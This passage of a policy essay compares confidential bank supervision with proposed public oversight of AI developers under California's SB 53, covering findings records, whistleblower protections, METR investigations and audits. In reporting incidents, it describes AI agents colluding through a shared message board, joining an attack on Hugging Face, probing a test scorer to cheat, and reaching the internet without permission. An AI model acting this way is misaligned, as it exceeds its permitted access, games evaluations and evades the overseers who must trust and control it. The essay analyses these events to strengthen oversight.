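Supervisors told Mehran and Spatt that such delays can last for several quarters or longer. Some said they had seen the need for a downgrade but had to put it off for no objective reason. In the meantime, the bank may lose its best chance to restructure or sell itself to a healthier one. If ratings were public, analysts would notice late downgrades and supervisors would have to justify them. Mehran and Spatt concede that this probably wouldn't have saved Silicon Valley Bank.

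But publicity would also make each downgrade more damaging to the bank. An examiner who hesitates now because the managers will complain may hesitate even longer if the downgrade could drive away depositors. William Isaac, who led the FDIC in the early 1980s and wanted depositors to do more to discipline banks, opposes publishing ratings for this reason. He wrote in The Hill that examiners would probably rate banks, especially large ones, more favorably than their instincts suggested.

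The experience of 1989 is some evidence against Isaac, since regulators issued more orders even though public orders did banks more harm. But ratings are easier to soften than orders. Every bank gets a rating, and an examiner torn between a 2 and a 3 can choose the 2 without anyone knowing the decision was close.

Isaac also fears bank runs. Mehran and Spatt call this fear a myth, and point to leaks of confidential information in 2023 and 2024 that caused no trouble. The 2024 leak revealed that 11 of 22 large banks were rated 3 for operational risk and governance, but a number like that gives depositors little reason to leave any particular bank. Gulf News' *Regulators can help with selective disclosures* offers a better example. When the Senate revealed that supervisors had cut JPMorgan's secret rating, customers didn't rush to withdraw their money. But JPMorgan was a strong bank, so its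 case is weak evidence of what would happen to a small bank rated 5. Isaac writes in *Why regulators' confidential bank ratings should not be public information* that roughly half of the banks with that rating recover, and that publicity would leave them less time to do so.

*The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure* (Prescott and Slivinski, 2009) adds to the argument that secrecy keeps banks candid. It argues that if ratings are public, a bank that admits a problem has to deal with the market as well as the examiner, so it will be least candid when it is in trouble. Mehran and Spatt would answer this with heavier penalties for banks that mislead examiners. Such penalties are better at deterring managers from lying than from keeping quiet about a worry.

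Making publication voluntary wouldn't avoid the problem, because banks with good ratings would announce them and expose the rest. For AI developers, which don't face bank runs, this exposure might be an advantage. If officials gave a letter to each developer confirmed to have no unresolved safety problems, those developers would publish their letters, and customers could ask the others why they hadn't published one.

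### Ways to publish less than the rating

Some proposals fall between secrecy and full, immediate disclosure. ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC’s Hoenig Calls for Disclosure of Large Bank Exam Info* (2016) reports that Thomas Hoenig, then the FDIC's vice chairman, suggested that large banks disclose examiners' most significant findings, such as concerns about weak controls. William Dudley, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, proposed waiting about six months before disclosure so that a bank could fix simple problems and start on harder ones. Future of Capitalism's *Dudley Pushes Transparency in Bank Regulation* (2024) expresses doubt that this would do more than postpone a panic. The delay would probably help a bank with a badly run computer system more than one with billions of dollars of bad loans.

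Outsiders may already be able to partly infer the secret ratings of the very largest banks. Brookings' *Why bank regulators should make their secret ratings public* points out that the FDIC regularly publishes the total assets of all banks rated 4 or 5. If the total jumped from $60 billion to $1,060 billion, only a few banks would be big enough to explain it.

Isaac would publish the facts behind a rating, along with any enforcement action, but keep the rating itself secret. Some evidence suggests this can work. Jordan's *Pricing Bank Stocks* studied 35 bank holding companies during New England's property slump, from 1988 to mid-1990. Supervisors lowered ratings after 29 of their 51 examinations. Share prices didn't fall unusually in the quarter of a downgrade but did in the next one, when the banks published accounts showing larger losses and more bad loans. Investors thus didn't need to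 see the ratings to learn much of what the examiners had found, but they learned it about three months later.

Some of the benefit doesn't require publication. American regulators didn't show banks their own CAMELS ratings until 1997. Gopalan (2022), in *The effects of ratings disclosure by bank regulators*, found that after the change, the affected banks began setting aside money for bad loans more promptly.

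Tarullo's worry that publicity would make supervisors more informal applies to all these schemes. If orders have to be public, a supervisor who wants to spare a bank publicity can ask for a secret memorandum of understanding instead. If memoranda had to be public too, the supervisor could make the request by telephone. Regulators issued more formal orders after 1989, but Kleymenova and Tomy counted only formal actions, so their count doesn't show whether secret agreements also became more common.

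### Credit Suisse's 382 problems

Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, repeatedly investigated and reprimanded Credit Suisse before the bank collapsed in March 2023 and UBS took it over. According to FINMA (2023), it had opened 43 preliminary investigations since 2012, issued nine reprimands and filed 16 criminal charges. It had completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank and three against individuals. Between 2018 and 2022 it carried out 108 on-site reviews and recorded 382 points that required action, 113 of which it considered high or critical risks.

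Most of this happened out of public view. The Swiss Times' *FINMA wants new instruments after CS crisis* notes that FINMA's enforcement proceedings often don't become public. FINMA also had no power to fine the bank. In its report on the collapse, it asked for that power and for the power to publish enforcement proceedings regularly. FINMA (2024) repeated the request after a parliamentary inquiry and said it lacked tools its foreign counterparts had.

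The figures FINMA presents as evidence that it had exhausted its powers count only its own actions. They don't show how many of the 382 points the bank had dealt with or how long the worst ones had stayed open. If the bank fixed most of them within months, its collapse had other causes. If the same 50 problems came back every year, FINMA should have changed its approach or asked parliament for more powers much sooner.

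Publication might have helped if it had started early. FINMA complains that the main shareholders made little use of their influence over pay, which stayed high even in years with large losses. If they had known in 2018 about the growing number of unresolved problems, they would have had a better reason to object. By the summer of 2022, when FINMA was asking the bank to prepare to sell parts of itself, the same news could easily have sped up the withdrawals.

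Publicity also doesn't guarantee that anyone will react. The parliamentary inquiry criticised FINMA for a concession on the bank's capital with no limit on amount or duration. As FINMA notes in its annual report for 2024, the concession was lawful, and the public had been able to read about it.

### What an AI authority could publish

Published orders already let outsiders check bank supervisors to some extent. In July 2026 Banking Dive reported a Brookings count showing that the three federal agencies averaged 341 enforcement actions a year from 2017 to 2019 and 263 from 2023 to 2025. The Federal Reserve's annual average fell from 81 to 42. Other researchers have used such records to test for political influence. Mehran and Spatt cite a study by Thomas Lambert, which found that regulators were nearly 44% less likely to act against banks that lobbied. Cato Institute's *Lobbying on Regulatory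 Enforcement Actions*, a summary of Lambert's work, treats capture as the more likely explanation but doesn't rule out more innocent ones.

The number of enforcement orders can't show whether supervisors have become lenient, banks have become safer, or the two now settle matters privately. The Volcker Alliance's *Federal Reserve Supervision and Disclosure of Enforcement Data* therefore proposes that the Federal Reserve publish the share of formal actions that began as informal ones and the average time it took to escalate them. The Fed could publish both figures without releasing any examination reports.

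An AI authority could go further and publish a short entry for every supervisory finding, giving the developer's name, the general category of the problem, the date officials raised it, the deadline, and whether the developer had fixed it. The Federal Reserve's public file of formal orders is quite similar, with columns for the party, the type of action, and its start and end dates, according to AI Analytics. Fixed columns would leave less room for the boilerplate that began appearing in bank orders after 1989.

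Consider an invented developer called Larkfield. On 1 December 2027 its public record looks like this:

| Category | Raised | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of internal tests | 10 January | 10 March | Open; no further action |
| Agents' access to outside systems | 14 June | 14 July | Closed 9 July; officials checked the fix |
| Incident reporting | 2 August | 1 September | Closed 30 August on the company's word |

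The confidential file on the first finding records that Larkfield's monitors cover only a third of its overnight hacking tests, and identifies the tests they miss. An attacker, or an AI agent trying to escape, could use that information, but the public entry doesn't contain it. The entry still gives a legislator enough reason to call the head of the authority to a hearing, because it shows that officials found a problem with monitoring 325 days ago, that Larkfield is 266 days late in fixing it, and that officials have taken no further action.

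The legislator can't tell whether the finding is serious. Officials could add a grade, but they would then face the same pressure to be lenient that bank examiners would face if CAMELS ratings were public. A deadline is a rough substitute, since officials will presumably allow less time to fix something dangerous. Larkfield may also have a good excuse, such as waiting for new equipment, so the law should let it publish a short reply.

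The record could also mislead. A competitor with no entries may be very careful, or officials may never have inspected it, so the authority would need to publish when it last inspected each company. If officials closed a finding when Larkfield promised a fix, then opened another for the same problem a month later, the problem could look new. Repeated findings should therefore keep their original date.

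Some categories would be unsafe to publish. In a broader defense of confidentiality, Esther George (2020), then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, warned that exposing weak controls in a bank's critical systems could endanger the bank. An entry showing that Larkfield had left a problem with the security of its model weights open for 200 days would invite theft. Replacing the category with "withheld" would still reveal a security problem if officials never withheld anything else. It would be safer to leave such findings out of the company's record until it had fixed them, and to include them in an industry-wide total.

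A short delay before publishing the other entries would give companies time to fix easy problems, as Dudley suggested for banks. Six months seems too long for AI, but 30 days might be enough.

None of this is possible in California yet, because SB 53 gives officials no procedure for issuing findings. If legislators create one, they should define a finding as any written request to correct a safety problem, whatever officials call it. Otherwise an official who wanted to avoid questions about Larkfield's monitoring could label a request a "suggestion" and keep it out of the record.

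## How outsiders can check a confidential regime

When supervisors' files are secret, Congress relies on reviewers who can read the files and report their findings without publishing everything. Banking has several kinds of reviewers, but much of their most revealing work starts only after a bank has failed.

### Who checks the bank examiners

The inspector general of a federal banking agency can read its examination reports and question its examiners. When a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than a set amount, currently $50 million, the inspector general must review the failure, normally within six months. Without such a review, the public might never have learned that supervisors dropped an enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank in 2021.

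Some inspectors general are more independent than others. The president appoints the FDIC's inspector general with the Senate's consent, while the chair of the Federal Reserve appoints the Federal Reserve's. Even so, the Federal Reserve's inspector general criticised supervisory staff more than Barr's internal review did.

Auditors from the Government Accountability Office can read the files of banks that are still open, but the law generally forbids them to reveal which banks those are. They can therefore tell Congress, without starting a run on a particular bank, that examiners are slow to escalate problems. Congressional committees can also demand files themselves, though they have to know what to ask for. Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act doesn't block these demands, because it applies only to requests from the public.

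Reviewing a failure afterwards makes reasonable sense for banks, because money can repair much of the damage. The government protected all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, and charges on other banks refill the insurance fund. The review can help supervisors with the next bank. But if someone steals the weights of a dangerous model, or uses a model to make and release a pathogen, even a good report six months later can't recover the weights or the pathogen.

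A bank failure is also impossible to hide, so it reliably triggers a review. If officials ignore a developer's warning and nothing goes wrong, no event prompts anyone to review what they did. SB 53 doesn't require an independent review of the officials even when something does go wrong.

The officials who oversee AI could be checked fairly easily before a disaster. Six developers filing quarterly would produce only 24 internal-use summaries a year. The California State Auditor, who carries out audits for the legislature and can read state agencies' confidential records, could read all 24 and see what officials did about each. The auditor could then publish how many summaries raised a serious concern and how many of those concerns led to a request or a referral.

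### The first yearly summaries

The public will instead get a yearly report from the Office of Emergency Services. SB 53, as published by Counsel Stack, requires the report to contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents. The first is due to the legislature on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official listing. The attorney general must produce a similar report about warnings from employees.

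The first report may omit the attack on Hugging Face, because a state official has said that the attack fell below the reporting threshold. The report could truthfully list no incidents for 2026, and a legislator would learn very little from that. It also covers only incidents, so the state doesn't have to include what it learned from the internal-use summaries.

Keeping companies anonymous in the state's reports will be hard. In late January 2026, the Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted two publicly known frontier developers under the law, OpenAI and xAI, of which only OpenAI qualified as large. If only two companies are covered and the state publishes one incident, the company that didn't submit it can identify the one that did. The number of covered developers has probably grown since January.

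Removing names also hides whether, say, six incidents happened at six companies or all at one. Legislators need to know this because the two cases call for quite different responses. The office could help by publishing how many developers sent reports and the largest number that came from any one of them. It could also publish how many reports arrived late, how often officials asked for more information, and how many cases they sent to the attorney general. Those figures would mostly describe the officials' work, so there is less reason to hide them.

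### What employees can safely report

An employee may know about an incident that a company never reported. SB 53 protects some employees who speak up. San Francisco Public Press compared versions of the bill and found that early drafts also covered contractors, company officers and board members. In early September 2025, shortly before passing the bill, lawmakers limited the new protection to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents."

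The law protects employees somewhat better than the newspaper's article suggests. The article implies that even these employees are protected only after harm has happened or if they can predict a catastrophe. As the Institute for Law and AI explains, any employee can report a suspected violation of the law to the government, and SB 53 created new violations to report. These include hiding a critical safety incident, misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and a large developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. The narrower group can also report some dangers that break no law, before anyone is hurt.

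Suppose someone at OpenAI had wanted to tell the state in May 2026 that agents were reaching the internet without permission. If that broke OpenAI's published framework, any employee could have reported it. Otherwise, the employee would have needed to belong to the narrower group and have reasonable cause to believe that the problem created a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law sets a very high threshold for such a risk, so most engineers would want legal advice first, and some would keep quiet.

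New York's general whistleblower law protects employees who reasonably believe there is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and it sets no minimum number of deaths.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, defended a narrower law. He told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had protection, some would use it unfairly against companies, and that developers had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. His argument would be stronger if the law protected people who went to journalists, but it covers reports to the government or inside the company, and the state can keep employees' reports out of public records.

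The most worrying omission is that contractors have no protection from retaliation. Developers often hire them to look for weaknesses in models, so they may see problems before permanent staff do. The Institute for Law and AI adds that outside evaluators are also unprotected, even when they help a government investigation.

The state's fine for retaliating against an employee is also small, at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. Employees can sue as well, and the law makes it easier for them to prove retaliation, but Tech Policy Press expects the law's qualifications to make these cases long and expensive.

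SB 53 has stronger rules for reporting inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel, update the employee who made the report every month, and inform the board every quarter. If the OpenAI employee had used such a channel in May, directors might have heard about the problem before July.

None of this protects a state official who thinks colleagues are ignoring an alarming summary. A separate California law lets state employees report gross misconduct or incompetence to the State Auditor, but the official would have to show that ignoring the summary met that standard. A new AI office should tell its staff when they can take such a concern to the auditor or a legislative committee.

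### What a company tells its investors

Anthropic's 2026 securities filings are public because a company that wants to sell shares to the public has to disclose important risks to its business. Investors can sue if it misleads them. A developer may therefore have to tell investors something it could otherwise have told only the government.

In October, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. On 10 November it said in an amended filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for progress accelerated by AI. The company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it had not observed that much acceleration from current models.

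This reveals more than an anonymised state summary would, and it named the company. But the filing is about what could cost investors money. A company might not have to disclose an internal accident that nearly hurt many people if the accident was unlikely to affect its finances, but it might have to disclose a minor safety problem that threatened a large contract. Companies also protect themselves by listing many possible risks in general terms, so a reader may not notice which ones have already started to happen.

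A developer that doesn't sell securities to the public doesn't have to publish such a filing, so stock market rules can usefully add to a safety regime but would be a poor basis for one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have also let outside researchers see nonpublic evidence. Two investigations by the nonprofit METR show what this access can achieve and how much the results depend on the company.

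The first was at OpenAI, where two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days after the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and the researchers concentrated on the last week. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

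The researchers found that about 1,200 agents, including the roughly 700 that joined the attack, had cooperated through a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them separate. They also questioned the usual explanation that the agents were trying to steal the test answers. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Officials might draw a different lesson, since hiding the answers more carefully wouldn't remove that motive.

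OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information, but METR says the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report describes. Readers can see messages, examples of the agents' reasoning and an account of the methods, but they still have to trust the researchers about much else. The material included about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so the researchers relied heavily on AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable" to analyse it.

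The investigation left out earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own inquiry, and the company's planned fixes. It therefore didn't examine why OpenAI's staff failed to act on the warnings in May and June, which an inspector general reviewing a failed bank would have treated as a central question.

The other investigation, at Anthropic, went deeper into the company but gave readers less that they could check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the development of Anthropic's models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work lasted eleven weeks, occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and included about 15 interviews.

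METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called that estimate very uncertain. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

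| | OpenAI, August 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Question** | How agents behaved during the attack | How fast models are improving, and why |
| **Time at the company** | Six days | Eleven weeks |
| **Important limit** | OpenAI chose the dates and excluded its own response | Anthropic dropped a planned check of its computing use |
| **Redactions** | Little that mattered, beyond what the report describes | Most of the most informative evidence |
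| **What readers can check** | Examples of agents' messages and reasoning, and the methods | Estimates from benchmark scores, but not much of the internal evidence |

The difference doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic had more to hide. The agents' messages were mostly about cheating on one test, while details of how a company makes faster progress are valuable to its rivals. But the difference does mean that spending longer inside a company won't always make the public better informed.

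The check that Anthropic dropped would have measured how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR hadn't reached a conclusion when the check was dropped, so there is no evidence that the company was suppressing a bad result. But a bank can't cancel part of an examination halfway through, and a developer shouldn't be able to do so when an official is checking its safety promises.

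### What the public version left out

METR also saw the private version of a risk report that Anthropic published in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, but it called it plausible that the real figure was higher.

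The public statement would have left a reader more certain than Anthropic was, though it wasn't false and the company thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from models as of 15 July were low, but it also raised the possibility that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This shows what someone with access to both versions can contribute. A California official who noticed a similar difference in a confidential summary would have no clear procedure for telling the public.

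METR has been willing to criticise a company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with a staff survey. Anthropic still invited METR back, announcing in October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, says that the team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. But the November redactions show that a company can let evaluators publish their conclusion and still withhold much of the evidence for it.

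METR says in its report on OpenAI that it was conscious that it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions. It stands by its findings. An inspector with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who went to OpenAI, argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra says readers should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but shouldn't have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Published evidence also helps outsiders tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. This seems right, and it applies to government officials too. Where officials can't publish the evidence, they could at least follow METR's practice of listing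 the kinds of evidence they withheld and saying whether their conclusions depended on that evidence.

METR wants more investigations of this kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents and wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst. The researchers could run the models involved and study the training data. This would be the closest AI equivalent of the review after a bank failure, but it would cover only the developer, so someone else would have to investigate what the government had known.

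### Auditors who publish their conclusions

A more formal system would require developers to have regular audits. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors see a company's confidential information and publish their conclusions while keeping the sensitive details private. The auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full report.

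The proposal has four levels of assurance. Level 1 is roughly the best of current practice. At Level 2, auditors would get more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements, and look at a broader range of its risks. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At Level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither Level 3 nor Level 4 is feasible yet. How reassuring a good audit result is therefore depends on how much the auditors were able to check.

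An audit can also go out of date within days if a company changes its model or safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and want the conclusion to expire when those assumptions stop being true. For example, a finding that a company monitors all its hacking tests would lapse if the company started running tests on a new system without monitors. Some checks would have to run continuously for anyone to notice such a change.

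Cotra thinks enthusiasm for auditing is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are often too vague to verify. An auditor can check a claim that monitors covered 95% of tests, but can offer only an opinion on a claim that the risk is low. Audits could start with the first kind of claim while researchers gather better evidence on the second. Otherwise the public may mistake an expert's opinion for proof.

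In most industries, companies pay their own auditors. The energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for other work, so the firm had a lot to lose by upsetting its client. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

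Inspectors would help, but they would need oversight too. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the board that oversees auditors, and some KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, in either direction, and new ways to pay auditors.

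SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI models. It originally offered developers some legal protection if they obtained a certificate, which could have encouraged them to choose the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, introduced in the state the same year, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state, which would collect complaints about misconduct. This would have made bad auditors easier to identify but would not by itself have changed who paid them. The state's November 2026 proposal to choose each company's evaluator would do more to separate evaluators from the companies they assess.

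METR avoids some of the problem by refusing payment, but it still depends on companies for access. Its website lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners that have supplied access or free use of their models. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked the Senate to make audits mandatory and independent, because companies set the limits of voluntary commitments. The dropped check at Anthropic supports their argument. A good law would specify what auditors may see and let them finish their work even if the company changes its mind.

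The shortage of experts makes independence harder to protect. One contributor to *Trust but Verify*, the guide to SB 53 by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic and a third OpenAI. These moves are not improper, and the state needs people who understand its law. But people who make such moves may later have to judge the work of former colleagues, so auditors and officials should disclose these connections.

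### When the government needs the companies

Independent auditors matter more when the government has its own reasons to keep quiet. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to speed up its use of advanced AI. Another part of the Pentagon's leadership is now building the federal system for reporting AI incidents. As a customer, the department has good reason to learn of faults in the models it uses. But it also has a reason not to publicise faults in a model that soldiers already depend on, and not to withdraw that model.

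SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer may not have to include the risks of a lawful military project in its summaries for California. San Francisco Public Press warns that employees who raise concerns about such a project could lack protection. The exclusion probably doesn't cover loss of control that causes death or injury, because that category in the law doesn't depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. Still, California could know very little about one of the most dangerous uses of a model developed in the state.

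Secrecy may be justified for a military project, but congressional committees and outside inspectors with security clearances could still read the reports and check what officials did about them. They should also be able to find out when the government classifies a developer's report. Otherwise, a safety warning could be removed from the ordinary system without outsiders knowing to ask for it.

States have conflicts of interest too. The San Francisco Public Press cited a forecast that AI will add more than $400 billion to California's economy by 2030. The newspaper tried to find out who had asked for the late changes to SB 53. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, said he couldn't remember the details, and the legislature released letters to its committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. Voters have no good way to find out why the changes were made, though there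 may be innocent reasons for all of them.

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the agency in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate commission. An AI safety office could similarly be independent of the departments that buy AI or promote the industry. Its head could have a fixed term and a duty to report to legislators, including members of the opposition.

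Sending reports to several governments would also help. New York's financial regulator has less at stake in a Pentagon project than the Pentagon does, and the European Commission has less reason to protect an American company than the U.S. government does. They might notice problems that U.S. officials would prefer to ignore, if the law let them see the evidence.

But the federal government is trying to reduce the states' role. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states that kept them. The organisations that wrote to the Senate asked it not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. If Congress replaced them anyway and left incident reporting to the Pentagon, American developers would send their safety warnings to a department that is also one of their customers.
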